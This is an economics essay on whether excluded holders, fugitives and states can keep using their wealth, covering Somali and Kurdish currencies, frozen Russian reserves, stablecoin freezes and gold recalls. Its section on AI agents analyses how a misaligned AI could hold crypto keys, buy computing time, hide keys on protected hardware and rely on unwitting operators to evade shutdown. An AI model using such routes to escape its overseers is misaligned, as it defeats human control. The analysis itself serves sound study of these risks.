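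The numbers are illustrative, and the model understates the holder's chances of buying in one way. It has him search at random for every purchase, when in practice he would go back to a baker who had accepted his money. But he also needs things other than bread. If the one seller in ten who accepts him never stocks medicine, his acceptance rate for medicine is zero, and searching longer won't help. Urgency has much the same effect as pursuit. Someone who can survive for only about a week without a drug has a ρ of roughly 52, even if nobody is pursuing him.

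Asking sellers to take the money may also be dangerous, and patience protects a holder's wealth only if he can ask safely. Suppose one refusal in twenty leads to a report and a seizure. With an acceptance rate of 0.1, the patient holder meets nine unwilling sellers a year, which adds 0.45 to his ρ and cuts the value he keeps from 95% to 67%. With an acceptance rate of 0.01, the value he keeps falls from 67% to about 16%.

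If a holder can spend only one unit per meeting, each additional unit is worth less to him than the one before, because he has to make the first purchase before he can start looking for the second. At an acceptance rate of 0.1, the tenth unit is worth 61% of u to the patient holder, while the second is worth only 3% of u to the hunted one.

### Buying through a front

An excluded holder can raise his acceptance rate by sending somebody else to the shop. This stand-in's closest equivalent in the search literature is the middleman. Lagos and colleagues describe a model by Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in which producers can sell to consumers directly or through a middleman. In the original version, where bargaining is even and storage is free, middlemen trade only if they meet consumers more often than producers do. In a more general version, a producer may be so bad at finding consumers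 that the market opens only if middlemen are active. The excluded holder is in a similar position, except that he has money and is looking for goods.

The formula gives the largest fee a holder should be willing to pay the front, assuming every seller accepts the front and using him doesn't change the risk of seizure. If the holder's own acceptance rate is 0.1, the patient holder keeps 95% of his money on his own and 99.5% before fees through the front, so he should pay at most about 4%. The hunted holder keeps 17% on his own and 67% before fees through the front, so he gains from using the front at any fee below 75%. If the acceptance rate is 0.01, the largest fees rise to 33% for the patient holder and 97% for the hunted one.

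The actual fee depends on bargaining. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the hunted holder in the first case pays 37.5% and the patient one about 2%. Competition among several fronts would lower both figures, though a fugitive may not be able to seek competing offers.

The front may also keep the money. An excluded holder often cannot sue him, so the arrangement depends largely on the front wanting future business. Lagos and colleagues derive a similar condition for credit, where people keep their promises only if they are patient enough and others are likely enough to catch a breach.

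Suppose a front handles 100 four times a year for a 10% fee. He earns 40 a year, and if he discounts the future at 5%, his future fees are worth about 800, far more than the other 90 he could steal from a single job. But if he expects the authorities to catch his employer within about ten weeks, those fees are worth only 8, and he gains more by stealing the 90. Holders therefore have the least reason to trust a front when they most need one. A holder could still buy loyalty with a fee of about 56%, which makes honesty pay as well as theft. He would then keep about 30% of the value of his money, more than the 17% he could keep alone.

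Another solution is for the holder to pay later. Rubinstein and Wolinsky discuss a consignment contract, under which the middleman pays the producer only after selling the goods. A front could do the reverse, buying with his own money and collecting from the holder on delivery. The holder would not have to trust him with the purchase price, but the front would need enough money to make the purchase and would bear the risk that the authorities seize the holder's money before he collects.

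A larger fortune is harder to hold and spend through fronts. The patient holder's front, whose future fees are worth 800, can be trusted with 100 but not with 1,000, because he could steal the 1,000 and keep 900. Dividing the fortune among many fronts reduces what any one of them can take but adds people who might talk. If each of fifty fronts has an independent 2% chance of exposing the holder in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Large purchases also attract the kind of suspicion Mansfield had in mind. A clerk can buy groceries with cash without drawing attention, but if he buys a warehouse, people may wonder how he paid for it.

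Finally, a front is useful only if sellers and officials can't connect him to the holder. A banknote passed by hand may leave no trace of where the front got it, but a bank transfer records both names. With a complete history of the kind Kocherlakota imagined, a seller could see that the front's money came from the fugitive and refuse them both. The rule in *Miller v Race* doesn't protect a front who knows the notes are stolen, so the true owner might recover them from him, though not from an honest shopkeeper he has already paid.

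## Does money survive the state that issued it?

A fugitive's banknotes hold their value only while the currency does, and a currency can lose its issuer. In Somalia and northern Iraq, people kept using paper money for years after its issuer had collapsed or disowned it. On a strict reading of Knapp's state theory, that money should have failed, because no state office still accepted it in payment. Economists still disagree about why it kept circulating.

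### The Somali shilling after 1991

Somalia's president, Siad Barre, fled Mogadishu in January 1991. Looters wrecked the central bank that year, and the factions that had driven Barre out fought each other instead of forming a government. People kept using Somali shilling notes, although the notes had never carried a promise of redemption and there was no longer a national government to accept them for taxes or punish traders who refused them. At the end of March 1992, a dollar cost 3,800 shillings, so a 1,000-shilling note was worth about 26 cents.

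In *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, Luther and White looked for periods when the Somali shilling had no official support. They excluded the years when either of two regional governments might have supported it. Somaliland, in the northwest, declared independence in May 1991 and may have accepted shillings for taxes until January 1995, when it ended their legal tender status in favour of its own notes. Puntland, in the northeast, declared autonomy in August 1998 and soon began issuing imported shillings. That left January to May 1991 and January 1995 to August 1998, about four years in all.

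Somaliland's support for the Somali shilling probably mattered little even while it lasted. A new government would rather profit from issuing its own notes, so Somaliland's probably accepted shillings because the public already did. After replacing them with its own currency, it sold its stock of old notes to businessmen who traded in Somalia and Ethiopia.

The forgeries are also good evidence that the notes had value, because nobody would pay a foreign printer for paper that bought nothing. Mohamed Farah Aideed, a faction leader, ordered about 165 billion shillings from a Canadian printer in 1996, and Mogadishu businessmen imported another 60 billion in 2001. Luther and White cite an estimate of 481 billion unofficial shillings since 1991.

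Somalis could easily tell the copies from the originals but accepted both at the same value. *Orphaned currency* (2013) lists the reasons the economist Jamil Mubarak gave: the warlord who issued the notes used coercion, new notes initially sold at a 5% discount, and people believed that a central bank would eventually have to honour them. The coercion weakens Luther and White's case a little, since a militia that forces people to take its notes is doing part of what a state does. But coercion doesn't explain why people still accepted the original notes in early 1991, before there were any forgeries.

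### Why the shilling stopped falling

The forgeries were costly for anyone who held shillings. *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia* (Luther, 2015) reports that the value of the largest note fell from $0.30 in 1991 to $0.03 in 2008, an average loss of about 13% a year. It then stabilised, because a new note cost roughly 3 cents to produce.

According to Mises Wiki's *Somali shilling*, a forged 1,000-shilling note traded for about 12 cents in 1997 and 4 cents in late 2001, while printing and importing one cost about 3 cents. An importer's profit therefore fell from about 9 cents a note to 1 cent. Once a note was worth only 3 cents, importers had no reason to order more.

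This limit held only because forgers could not pass larger denominations. If they had introduced a 10,000-shilling note in 2008, it would have cost the same 3 cents to make but bought 30 cents' worth of goods, so they would have kept printing until it was worth only 3 cents. The 1,000-shilling note would then have been worth a third of a cent, and the forgers could have introduced an even larger note. Mubarak (2002), in *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia*, found that issuers held back because they feared the public would reject such notes. According to a notice of Luther's dissertation from George Mason University (2012), the average Somali would accept only denominations issued before 1991. However, businessmen in northern Mogadishu did get an unfamiliar note accepted, putting about 90 billion "New Somali shillings" into circulation using a design that the central bank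 had ordered before it collapsed.

### The Swiss dinar

In Iraq the issuer survived but disowned its own notes, as King (2004) recounts in *The institutions of monetary policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England. After the Gulf War of 1991, Baghdad lost control of the Kurdish north, and United Nations sanctions cut it off from its British banknote printer. The regime began printing poor-quality notes at home with Saddam Hussein's portrait on them. In May 1993 the central bank announced that it was withdrawing the old 25-dinar note, then the highest denomination, and gave citizens three weeks to exchange it. (Moneyness' *Disowned currency* (2013), a blog post that draws partly on newspapers of the time, gives six days, with the border closed throughout.) About five sevenths of these notes were in the north, where residents could not exchange them.

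The Kurds kept using the old notes, which became known as Swiss dinars because, according to King, the printing plates came from Switzerland. No government, central bank or legal tender law backed these notes, and nobody had issued any since 1989. The government in Baghdad increased the cash in circulation from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. By the time the regime fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth about 300 Saddam dinars.

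A fixed stock of notes will gain value against a currency whose issuer prints without restraint, but the Swiss dinar's rise against the US dollar is harder to explain. A dollar bought about 18 Swiss dinars in May 2002 and about 6 a year later, so the notes tripled in value although nobody had started to back them.

The prospect of war had changed. King compared the exchange rate with the price of a futures contract that paid 100 cents if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003, and found that the Swiss dinar strengthened as the contract's price rose. That autumn, the Swiss dinar fell along with the price of a similar contract on Saddam's capture by the end of the year. King inferred that people valued the notes because they expected the north to stay separate from Saddam's Iraq and a future monetary authority to honour them.

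The Kurdish government disliked the rise and tried to reverse it by paying more of its employees in dollars and warning speculators that Swiss dinars would be worthless in a united Iraq. But the speculators were right. On 7 July 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq after the invasion, announced a new dinar that would replace both currencies, at rates that made one Swiss dinar worth 150 Saddam dinars. The exchange ran from 15 October 2003 to 15 January 2004. A Kurd who had been unable to hand in a 25-dinar note in 1993 could now get as much for it as a southerner got for 3,750 Saddam dinars.

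The rate was barely half the Swiss dinar's peak, but it was generous relative to what the notes could buy. King reports that a rate of 128 would have equalised an engineer's wages in the two parts of the country, 133 the price of his suit, and 100 the price of his shoes.

### Habit, redemption or printing cost

Luther and White attribute the shilling's survival to inertia. A trader in Mogadishu in 1991 knew that other traders had all accepted shillings for nearly thirty years, and that they knew the same about him. Dollars, Saudi riyals and Ethiopian birr were also in use, but none was the obvious choice for everyone. The shilling was therefore a focal point, an option people choose without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. As in the town of a thousand sellers, nobody had a reason to stop accepting it before the others did.

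Luther and White state the idea more precisely with a threshold, g*, the smallest share of the population that must be government agents committed to accepting a currency for it to work as money. When a currency is new, g* may be well above zero. Each year of routine acceptance could lower it, and once it reaches zero, the currency can outlast the government. Luther and White think this happened to the shilling, which would hardly have existed without a government to launch it. They don't claim that g* falls to zero for every currency.

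*Disowned currency* raises a good objection to the inertia explanation. If the Kurds would accept any coloured paper out of habit, why didn't local businesses print their own and spend it? The Somali evidence suggests that people were attached to particular notes. Somalis took copies of familiar denominations but would probably have refused a note with an extra zero, and a Kurdish shopkeeper's private notes would have been even less familiar.

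Inertia explains much less of what happened in 2002. The Swiss dinar tripled in value within a year, which is too fast for a change in habit, and it moved with the odds of Saddam's fall, as King's account predicts. The Saddam dinar also supports his account. It weakened sharply because people feared that a new government would refuse to honor notes with the dictator's face on them, and it recovered somewhat when the Coalition began paying salaries in it.

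Expected redemption may have played some part in Somalia as well, given the belief that Mubarak described. According to Moneyness' *Bringing back the Somali shilling* (2017), the International Monetary Fund was by then working out a price at which a revived central bank could buy back old notes, including forgeries. The market price had hardly moved, but this is weak evidence against the redemption account, because forgers could print more notes whenever the price rose above their costs. The stronger objection is that Somalis would have had to keep believing in a buyback for decades with very little to encourage them.

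Mubarak's printing-cost account explains the level at which the shilling settled. Where anyone can print notes, the cost of printing limits how high their value can rise, but not how far it can fall. A used banknote, unlike gold, has no use except as money, and its holder can't return it to the printer for a refund. It is therefore misleading to go further, as Mises Wiki does, and call the notes commodity money worth their paper, ink and transport. Printing costs didn't limit the Swiss dinar's value in this way, because it was hard to copy and, as King notes, virtually free of counterfeits. That is probably why it could triple in value while the shilling could only fall or stay where it was.

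### When orphaned paper dies

Confederate dollars were worthless by the end of the American Civil War. Luther and White note in a footnote that the victorious Union repudiated them and replaced them with the US dollar. Somalia, by contrast, had no new national government, and nobody could force a replacement currency into use across the country.

Iraq is in some ways the closer comparison, since Baghdad had also repudiated the notes that the Kurds were using. But Baghdad didn't govern the north, whereas the Union governed the South after it won. When a new authority took over all of Iraq in 2003, it chose to redeem the notes. The Confederate case doesn't help decide between inertia and expected redemption as explanations, because both predict that the currency would collapse. Southerners had lost hope of redemption, and the US dollar was an obvious alternative.

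The shilling has since run into serious trouble without any conqueror or decree. In April 2026 traders in Mogadishu began refusing it. They told Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, in *انحسار الشلن الصومالي أمام رقمنة الاقتصاد المحلي*, that they could no longer restock with shillings and had turned to dollars and mobile payments. One trader said that even the man who sharpened her knives wanted a phone transfer instead of 7,000 shillings. Știrile ProTV's *După 35 de ani de bancnote false sau deteriorate, Somalia pregătește revenirea* also describes people tying torn notes together with string or rubber bands.

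These events fit the focal-point account fairly well. In 1991 traders had no obvious alternative to the shilling for small purchases, but by 2026 most could see that others preferred dollars on a phone. The events also show why printing cost was never a floor under the shilling's value. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الصومال... توقف تداول الشلن يعصف بالمشاريع الصغيرة* reports that Habiba Abdirahman Ali, a displaced mother of seven, closed her small shop on 17 April after finding that her savings of five million shillings could no longer buy any stock. The newspaper still valued them at $150, or 3 cents per 1,000 shillings, the same rate as in 2008.

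Somalia's government still plans to bring the shilling back. Axadle's *Somalia’s Currency Crisis Exposes Failures in Central Bank Leadership* describes a currency board, under which the central bank would peg new notes to the dollar and issue them only when it held enough foreign currency to back them. The new shilling would circulate alongside the dollar. The plan required new legislation, sufficient reserves and a printing contract, and the central bank's governor had set no launch date.

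Somalia's finance minister presented amendments to the central bank law to the Upper House at the start of November 2026 (allAfrica, *Somalia's Finance Ministry Says National Currency Will Be Printed Soon*, 2026). The house approved them a month later by 27 votes to none (allAfrica, *Somalia's Upper House Approves Amendments to Central Bank Law*, 2026). But the vote does not supply the reserves, and Somalis who have moved to dollars may see little reason to move back.

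### The issuer is only one party

The shilling and the Swiss dinar are evidence that money can keep its value after its issuer stops supporting it. They are much weaker evidence that it keeps its value for someone sellers refuse to deal with, because in both cases sellers were still willing to trade. The Kurds could ignore Baghdad's decree because they traded with one another and Baghdad could not punish them for it. If Kurdish sellers had refused to deal with one particular man, his Swiss dinars would have been useless to him whatever the exchange rate.

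The losses were also of a different kind, because they fell on everyone who held the currency. A shilling note lost nine tenths of its dollar value between 1991 and 2008. In the rule for surviving purchasing power, that fall reduces W, the market value of the holdings, but doesn't change the discount or the premium. An excluded holder would have borne the same loss, plus the cost of exclusion on what remained. A currency can survive without its issuer, but only if sellers accept it. Habiba Ali had no enemies among the wholesalers, but she still couldn't buy stock from them because they wouldn't accept her shillings.

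## Who must cooperate before an owner can use an asset?

Habiba Ali needed only one other person to cooperate, a wholesaler who would take her shillings. Someone whose wealth is held by a bank or broker needs several others to act before a seller is involved. An excluded holder needs only one willing seller, so if ten sellers each have an independent 10% chance of dealing with them, the chance that at least one will is about 65%. Intermediaries usually act in sequence, so all of them have to agree. If a payment passes through six and each has an independent 90% chance of handling it, the chance that it arrives is about 53%.

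One unwilling intermediary can stop a payment even when many sellers would accept it, unless the holder finds another route. Banks in one country also tend to refuse the same payments, because they obey the same laws and check the same sanctions lists.

### A deposit sent abroad and a share at a broker

Suppose a baker in Lisbon buys a $20,000 oven from a maker in Istanbul who wants to be paid in dollars. The baker's bank reduces his balance and sends a payment message, usually over the SWIFT network. The bank keeps a dollar account with a New York bank, its correspondent, which makes payments for it. The correspondent takes $20,000 from that account and pays the Turkish bank's own New York correspondent through a settlement system such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. The Turkish bank then credits the oven maker, who ships the oven.

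That makes six parties between the baker and the oven maker, and the baker has a contract only with his own bank. The New York banks owe him nothing, and he may never learn which of them objected. If he is on an American sanctions list, those banks generally have to hold the money rather than return it, so he can lose $20,000 by trying to pay. He could offer to pay in euros instead, which would avoid the New York banks, but he would then need other banks willing to handle the payment.

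A share involves more parties, because its owner must turn it into a deposit before he can spend it. If a family owns 100 shares in an American company, the company's register probably lists Cede & Co. as the holder instead of the family. Cede & Co. is a partnership that holds shares in its own name for the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for American securities. The depository's books show how many shares each broker has, and the books of the family's broker show the family's 100.

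Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the American states have adopted, calls the family's holding a security entitlement, meaning rights against the broker plus a proportionate interest in all the shares of that company that the broker holds. The broker must keep enough shares to cover its customers' holdings, pass on dividends and carry out orders to sell. If the broker fails, its ordinary creditors generally can't take the shares. But the family can normally enforce these rights only against its own broker, not against the depository or the company.

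Creditors with a court judgment against the family generally have to go through the broker too, by serving it with legal papers, as with the deposit in *Phoenix Bank*. The family is therefore poorly protected against an order addressed to the broker, even though it is well protected if the broker goes bankrupt.

The family can shorten the chain by having the company register the shares in the family's name. This removes the broker, the depository and Cede & Co., but leaves the transfer agent, the firm that keeps the company's register and records any sale. The family still needs a buyer, and the buyer's money will arrive in a bank account, so the family will then depend on the same chain as the baker.

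### Russia's frozen reserves

Central banks hold their foreign reserves through similar chains. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Bank of Russia had reserves of about $640 billion. Western governments banned transactions with it, and in March the Russian finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said about $300 billion was out of reach. Much of this was in securities at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels. Russia still owned the securities, but Euroclear could no longer follow its instructions.

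Russia had tried to prepare by cutting the dollar's share of its reserves from more than 40% at the start of 2018 to about 11% at the start of 2022, according to the Bank of Russia's figures. By then about 34% was in euros, 17% in yuan and 22% in gold held in Russia. Moving from dollars to euros protected Russia from the United States acting alone, but not from the United States and the European Union acting together. The share of its reserves that Russia could still reach, k in the rule for surviving purchasing power, was about 0.53. Most of that was gold and yuan, and Russia still needed China's cooperation to spend the yuan.

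The EU and the G7 countries froze about €300 billion in all, according to Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026), a Vietnamese report that relies partly on the Russian state agency TASS. Euroclear's share was €204 billion in September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026).

For almost four years, every member state had to agree to renew the EU freeze every six months, so any one government could have released the money. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. The same month, its leaders failed to agree on a plan to use the assets for Ukraine, mainly because Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared the legal and financial risks. Campaigners and Ukrainian officials have since proposed moving the assets to a new European custodian. Euroclear told the European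 Parliament on 19 November 2026 that no proposal it had seen adequately explained how member states would absorb the risk to financial institutions.

Freezing Russia's money was much easier than taking it would be, because the EU only had to stop a custodian from acting. To take the money, the EU would also have to convince other investors that their assets in Europe were safe. But the freeze alone is enough to stop Russia from spending it.

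Russia is losing the income as well. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026) reports that the assets had earned €3.6 billion so far in 2026. Euroclear passes most of these earnings to the EU to support Ukraine, and has made five payments totalling €8 billion since July 2024. The Commission maintains that the income does not belong to Russia. A Belgian legal source quoted by TASS compared this to telling a depositor that he doesn't own the interest on his account.

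Russia responded by suing in Moscow, where a court ordered Euroclear in May 2026 to pay the Bank of Russia about €200 billion in damages. An appeal court upheld the order. But the judgment is another claim, which Russian officials can collect only from Euroclear's assets in Russia unless a foreign court agrees to enforce it elsewhere. Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026).

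In July the EU went further. Эксперт's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* (2026) explains that courts in member states can now order a claimant to drop proceedings in Russia, or to stop seeking enforcement of a Russian judgment in "any jurisdiction", and can impose financial penalties if it disobeys. The Bank of Russia challenged this rule in September. *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also covers the case.

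Euroclear reported €233 million in direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures in 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. These direct costs were about 6% of what the frozen assets earned over the same period. Euroclear can cover them from those earnings, so it has little financial reason to give in.

### Dollar tokens that an issuer can freeze

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The holder has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, so he can pay a seller without asking a bank. But Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can block an address, which makes the tokens there unusable. The holder therefore needs the blockchain network to process his payment and the issuer not to block it. He also needs a seller who accepts the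 token, or an exchange and a bank that will convert it into ordinary money.

On 29 October 2026, thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of the crypto exchange Binance, mostly within about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) and the FBI both attribute the theft to North Korean state hackers. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion of the money within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that Circle froze more than $800 million. Freezes by other companies brought the total frozen to about $2.7 billion.

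Meanwhile, the thieves were exchanging stablecoins for other assets. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM Labs' estimate that they still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin "beyond any issuer's reach". The freezes had stopped about 42% of the stolen money, and the thieves still controlled about 38%. How much they kept depended largely on how much they could exchange before the issuers acted.

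Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, up from the $2.9 billion it reported in 2025. The Binance freeze accounts for over a third of the increase. In November 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC linked to the theft, according to *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026).

Few holders get frozen tokens back. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), a law firm's guide, finds that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blocked. CoinTurk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* (2026) reports a finding by the analysis firm BitOK that, on the Ethereum network, Tether had released 19% of the USDT frozen in the year to May 2025 but only 1.2% of that frozen in the following year. Holders in the second group had less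 time to win release, and many thieves presumably never ask for it, so these figures don't show how often innocent holders succeed.

Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to somebody else, and it says it has reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement. The original holder keeps his key but can't use it to move the destroyed tokens. Blocked addresses can still receive USDT. BitOK found that 463 blocked wallets had received another $65.7 million, which Tether later destroyed.

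### Bitcoin held with the owner's own key

Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, and an owner who holds his own key needs no custodian. He does need miners, who add payments to the shared ledger, to record his payment. But one miner can substitute for another, as one seller can. If one ignores his payment, another can include it and collect the fee. Miners can stop him at this stage only by refusing together on a very large scale.

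Unlike bitcoin, stablecoins have issuers that a court can order to freeze them. In November 2026 a court in Abu Dhabi froze up to $6.5 billion of the Binance thieves' assets worldwide, according to the German market report *Stablecoins* (2026). Binance's side served the order on about 26,000 wallet addresses. The order required the thieves to disclose under oath any assets worth more than $50,000, and required 18 companies, including Circle, to keep existing freezes in place. The companies risk their offices and licences if they disobey, whereas the thieves have little reason to comply. The court's file listed $1.42 billion of the stolen assets as bitcoin, which no company could freeze.

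A state can still take bitcoin if it gets the key. In February 2022 American authorities seized about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Arrested for Alleged Conspiracy to Launder $4.5 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* valued them at $3.6 billion. The couple who held the coins did not need a custodian for them, but had stored the keys with an online provider. Investigators found the keys by searching the couple's online accounts with a court's approval, TweakTown reports.

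The much larger Prince Group case is less clear. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They alleged that the coins were proceeds of fraud by Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and that he had personally held the keys. The government already had the coins when prosecutors filed the complaint, which didn't explain how it got them. Blockchain analysts have linked the coins to an apparent theft from a mining business called LuBian in December 2020. A Chinese state agency has accused the United States of the theft but has not proved it.

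Whatever happened, Chen could not ask a bank to reverse the transfer. Nobody can undo a bitcoin payment on the owner's behalf, so whoever gets hold of the key can take the coins for good.

### AI agents with their own keys

An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can use a private key much as a person can. Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that this is dangerous because nobody can stop a payment or freeze an account on a blockchain the way a bank can. They mention an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a token named GOAT and promoted the token until the agent's holding was worth more than $1 million.

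This goes too far as a general statement about blockchains. Marino and Juels acknowledge that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and that exchanges can demand identification. Even ether can sometimes be frozen. After the Binance theft, the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, blocked the movement of 8,426 stolen ether there. But the thieves were left with $2.4 billion, which suggests that Marino and Juels's description fits bitcoin and most of the stolen ether fairly well.

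The key still controls only the token and can't force an exchange to pay out dollars or a factory to ship an oven. Marino and Juels partly answer this by noting that a supplier may not know its customer is an AI. This is the stronger part of their argument, and it has little to do with custodians, since a fugitive spending banknotes also benefits when sellers don't know who he is.

Bitcoin is easier to trace than a banknote, however. Its public ledger records the amount of every payment and the addresses that sent and received it, but not the owners' names. If investigators connect an address to a misaligned AI, they can warn exchanges and sellers about money that came from it. There are ways to obscure the trail, so exchanges and sellers may not recognize all of that money.

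Whose cooperation an agent needs also depends on what it wants to buy. Someone has to receive an oven at a physical address, whereas a provider can supply computing time over the internet to a customer it never meets. An AI would probably need computing time more than almost anything else, which seriously weakens any plan to stop it by getting sellers to refuse.

But rented computing time is itself a claim, because the provider supplies it hour by hour and can switch the machine off once it learns who the customer is. If the agent has paid for a year in advance in bitcoin, no bank can reverse the payment. Marino and Juels describe smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that release payment automatically when their conditions are met. Such a contract could hold the money back until the provider delivers, and paying by the hour would also limit the loss, but neither would keep the machine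 running.

A person can memorise a key, but an agent's key will normally be on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy it. Marino and Juels point to projects that run agents on networks of protected hardware, designed to keep data confidential even from the operator. This could make the key much harder to steal. An operator who discovers the agent can still turn off their machine, so the agent would depend on other operators who don't know they are hosting it or don't object.

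## Can a state cancel cash and gold that it cannot find?

Nobody keeps a record of who has banknotes in a drawer or gold coins under a floorboard, so a state that wanted them all would have to search a huge number of homes. It can more easily announce that the old notes will stop being money on a certain date and that banks will exchange them for new ones until then. Owners then bring the notes in, and a clerk can take their names and ask where the money came from.

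Suppose a man has 100 in old notes that he has hidden from the tax office. If he exchanges them at the bank, he expects to lose 40 in back taxes and fines and keep 60. If the notes will be worthless after the deadline, he will go to the bank, because 60 is better than nothing. He would keep more if he paid someone else less than 40 to exchange the notes in their own name. But if a dealer abroad will give him 70 for the notes after the deadline, he has no reason to go to the bank himself.

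A deadline for exchanging an asset works only if the asset loses most of its value once the deadline passes. When Baghdad gave people three weeks to exchange old banknotes in 1993, it had little effect in northern Iraq, because the Kurds could keep spending the old notes among themselves. Gold is harder to cancel than paper money because foreigners will still buy it.

### The American gold recall of 1933

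*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued on 5 April, required Americans to hand over their gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates (notes payable in gold) by 1 May. Banks exchanged them for the same dollar amount in other currency, and the Treasury offered to cover reasonable transport costs. Each person could keep up to $100 in coin and certificates, and collectors could keep rare coins. People who used gold in industry, a profession or the arts could keep a working stock, and the order exempted gold held for foreign governments and central banks. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

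The order didn't make gold any less useful, so the government also had to close the markets for it. An order of 20 April, which the World Gold Council reproduces, barred gold exports without a licence. Later that year Roosevelt required a licence to acquire gold inside the country, except for the Federal Reserve Banks and banks passing surrendered gold on to them. Under the same order, owners who filed a return describing their gold were in effect applying for permission to keep it. Anyone hiding coins could no longer sell them openly to an ordinary buyer.

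People who obeyed lost no dollars but missed a large gain. The Gold Reserve Act of 30 January 1934 banned private ownership of most gold and raised the Treasury's price from $20.67 to $35 an ounce (Financial History, 2015). Someone who had surrendered 100 ounces had received $2,067 for gold that the Treasury now valued at $3,500, so his dollars were worth only 59 ounces at the new price.

Many people kept their coins. The economics website Econlib quotes a footnote in which Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz tried to trace $287 million of gold coin that was unaccounted for in January 1934. Known losses, unrecorded exports and later returns explained less than half of it, and Friedman and Schwartz concluded that most of it was "retained illegally in private hands". At the old price, $287 million was about 14 million ounces. *Why The U.S. Government Will Never Confiscate Gold Again*, a commentary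 by the consultancy CPM Group, cites a Treasury estimate that 58 million ounces of coin and certificates had been issued as of February 1933. The missing coin would be about a quarter of that, but the comparison is rough because the Treasury figure includes certificates.

The revaluation made hiding gold more attractive than the government presumably wanted. Someone who hid $1,000 of coin gained about $693. Ignoring the risk of prison, a $10,000 fine outweighs that gain only if the holder puts his chance of being caught above about 7%. But nobody could count on the gain in April 1933, and a holder who wanted to spend it had to smuggle the coins abroad or find a buyer willing to break the law.

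### What the government owed to people promised gold

In February 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court decided the Gold Clause Cases. One of them, *Nortz v. United States*, concerned a man who had held gold certificates with a face value of $106,300. The Treasury had paid him in ordinary currency. He claimed that gold was worth $33.43 an ounce, which would have left him roughly $65,000 short. The Court reasoned that he had lost nothing, because if the Treasury had given him gold coin, he would have had to surrender it for the same number of dollars, and the United States had no free market in gold that could set a higher price.

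*Perry v. United States* concerned a $10,000 government bond that promised payment in gold coin of the old standard. Honouring this promise at the new gold price would have cost about $16,900. About $21 billion of federal debt carried a similar clause in May 1933, according to the government's brief, which the U.S. Supreme Court cited. The Court refused to let Congress repudiate the promise, reasoning that if Congress could change the standard of payment, it could change the amount as well. Yet Perry won no money, because he had not shown an actual loss and the Court thought that paying him what he asked would be "an unjustified enrichment".

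McReynolds, writing for the four dissenting justices, called the result a "confiscation of property rights". The majority's reasoning looks circular to someone holding gold, because the government had closed the market and then relied on the absence of a market to deny that he had lost anything. But the majority had a fair point about purchasing power, since Perry's $10,000 bought as much in American shops as anybody else's. He had lost the chance to profit from gold, which he could have done only abroad or illegally.

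### India voids 86% of its cash

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, would cease to be legal tender at midnight. Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Cash and the Economy*, calculate that these notes made up 86% of the currency in circulation. Most people had until 31 December to deposit them. Customers who had not met the banks' identity rules could deposit no more than Rs 50,000 (about $750). Others could deposit more, but doing so put a large sum on record in their names.

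One of the main targets was "black money", meaning cash that people had earned corruptly or hidden from the tax office. Early on, some observers expected its holders to let it expire rather than explain where it came from, which would have allowed the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, to write off part of what it owed noteholders. But 69% of the notes had come back by the end of November and 97% by the end of December. Scroll.in's *Over 99% of banned notes in circulation before demonetisation have been returned* reports the final count as Rs 15,310.73 billion out of Rs 15,417.93 billion, or 99.3%, which left about Rs 107 billion unreturned.

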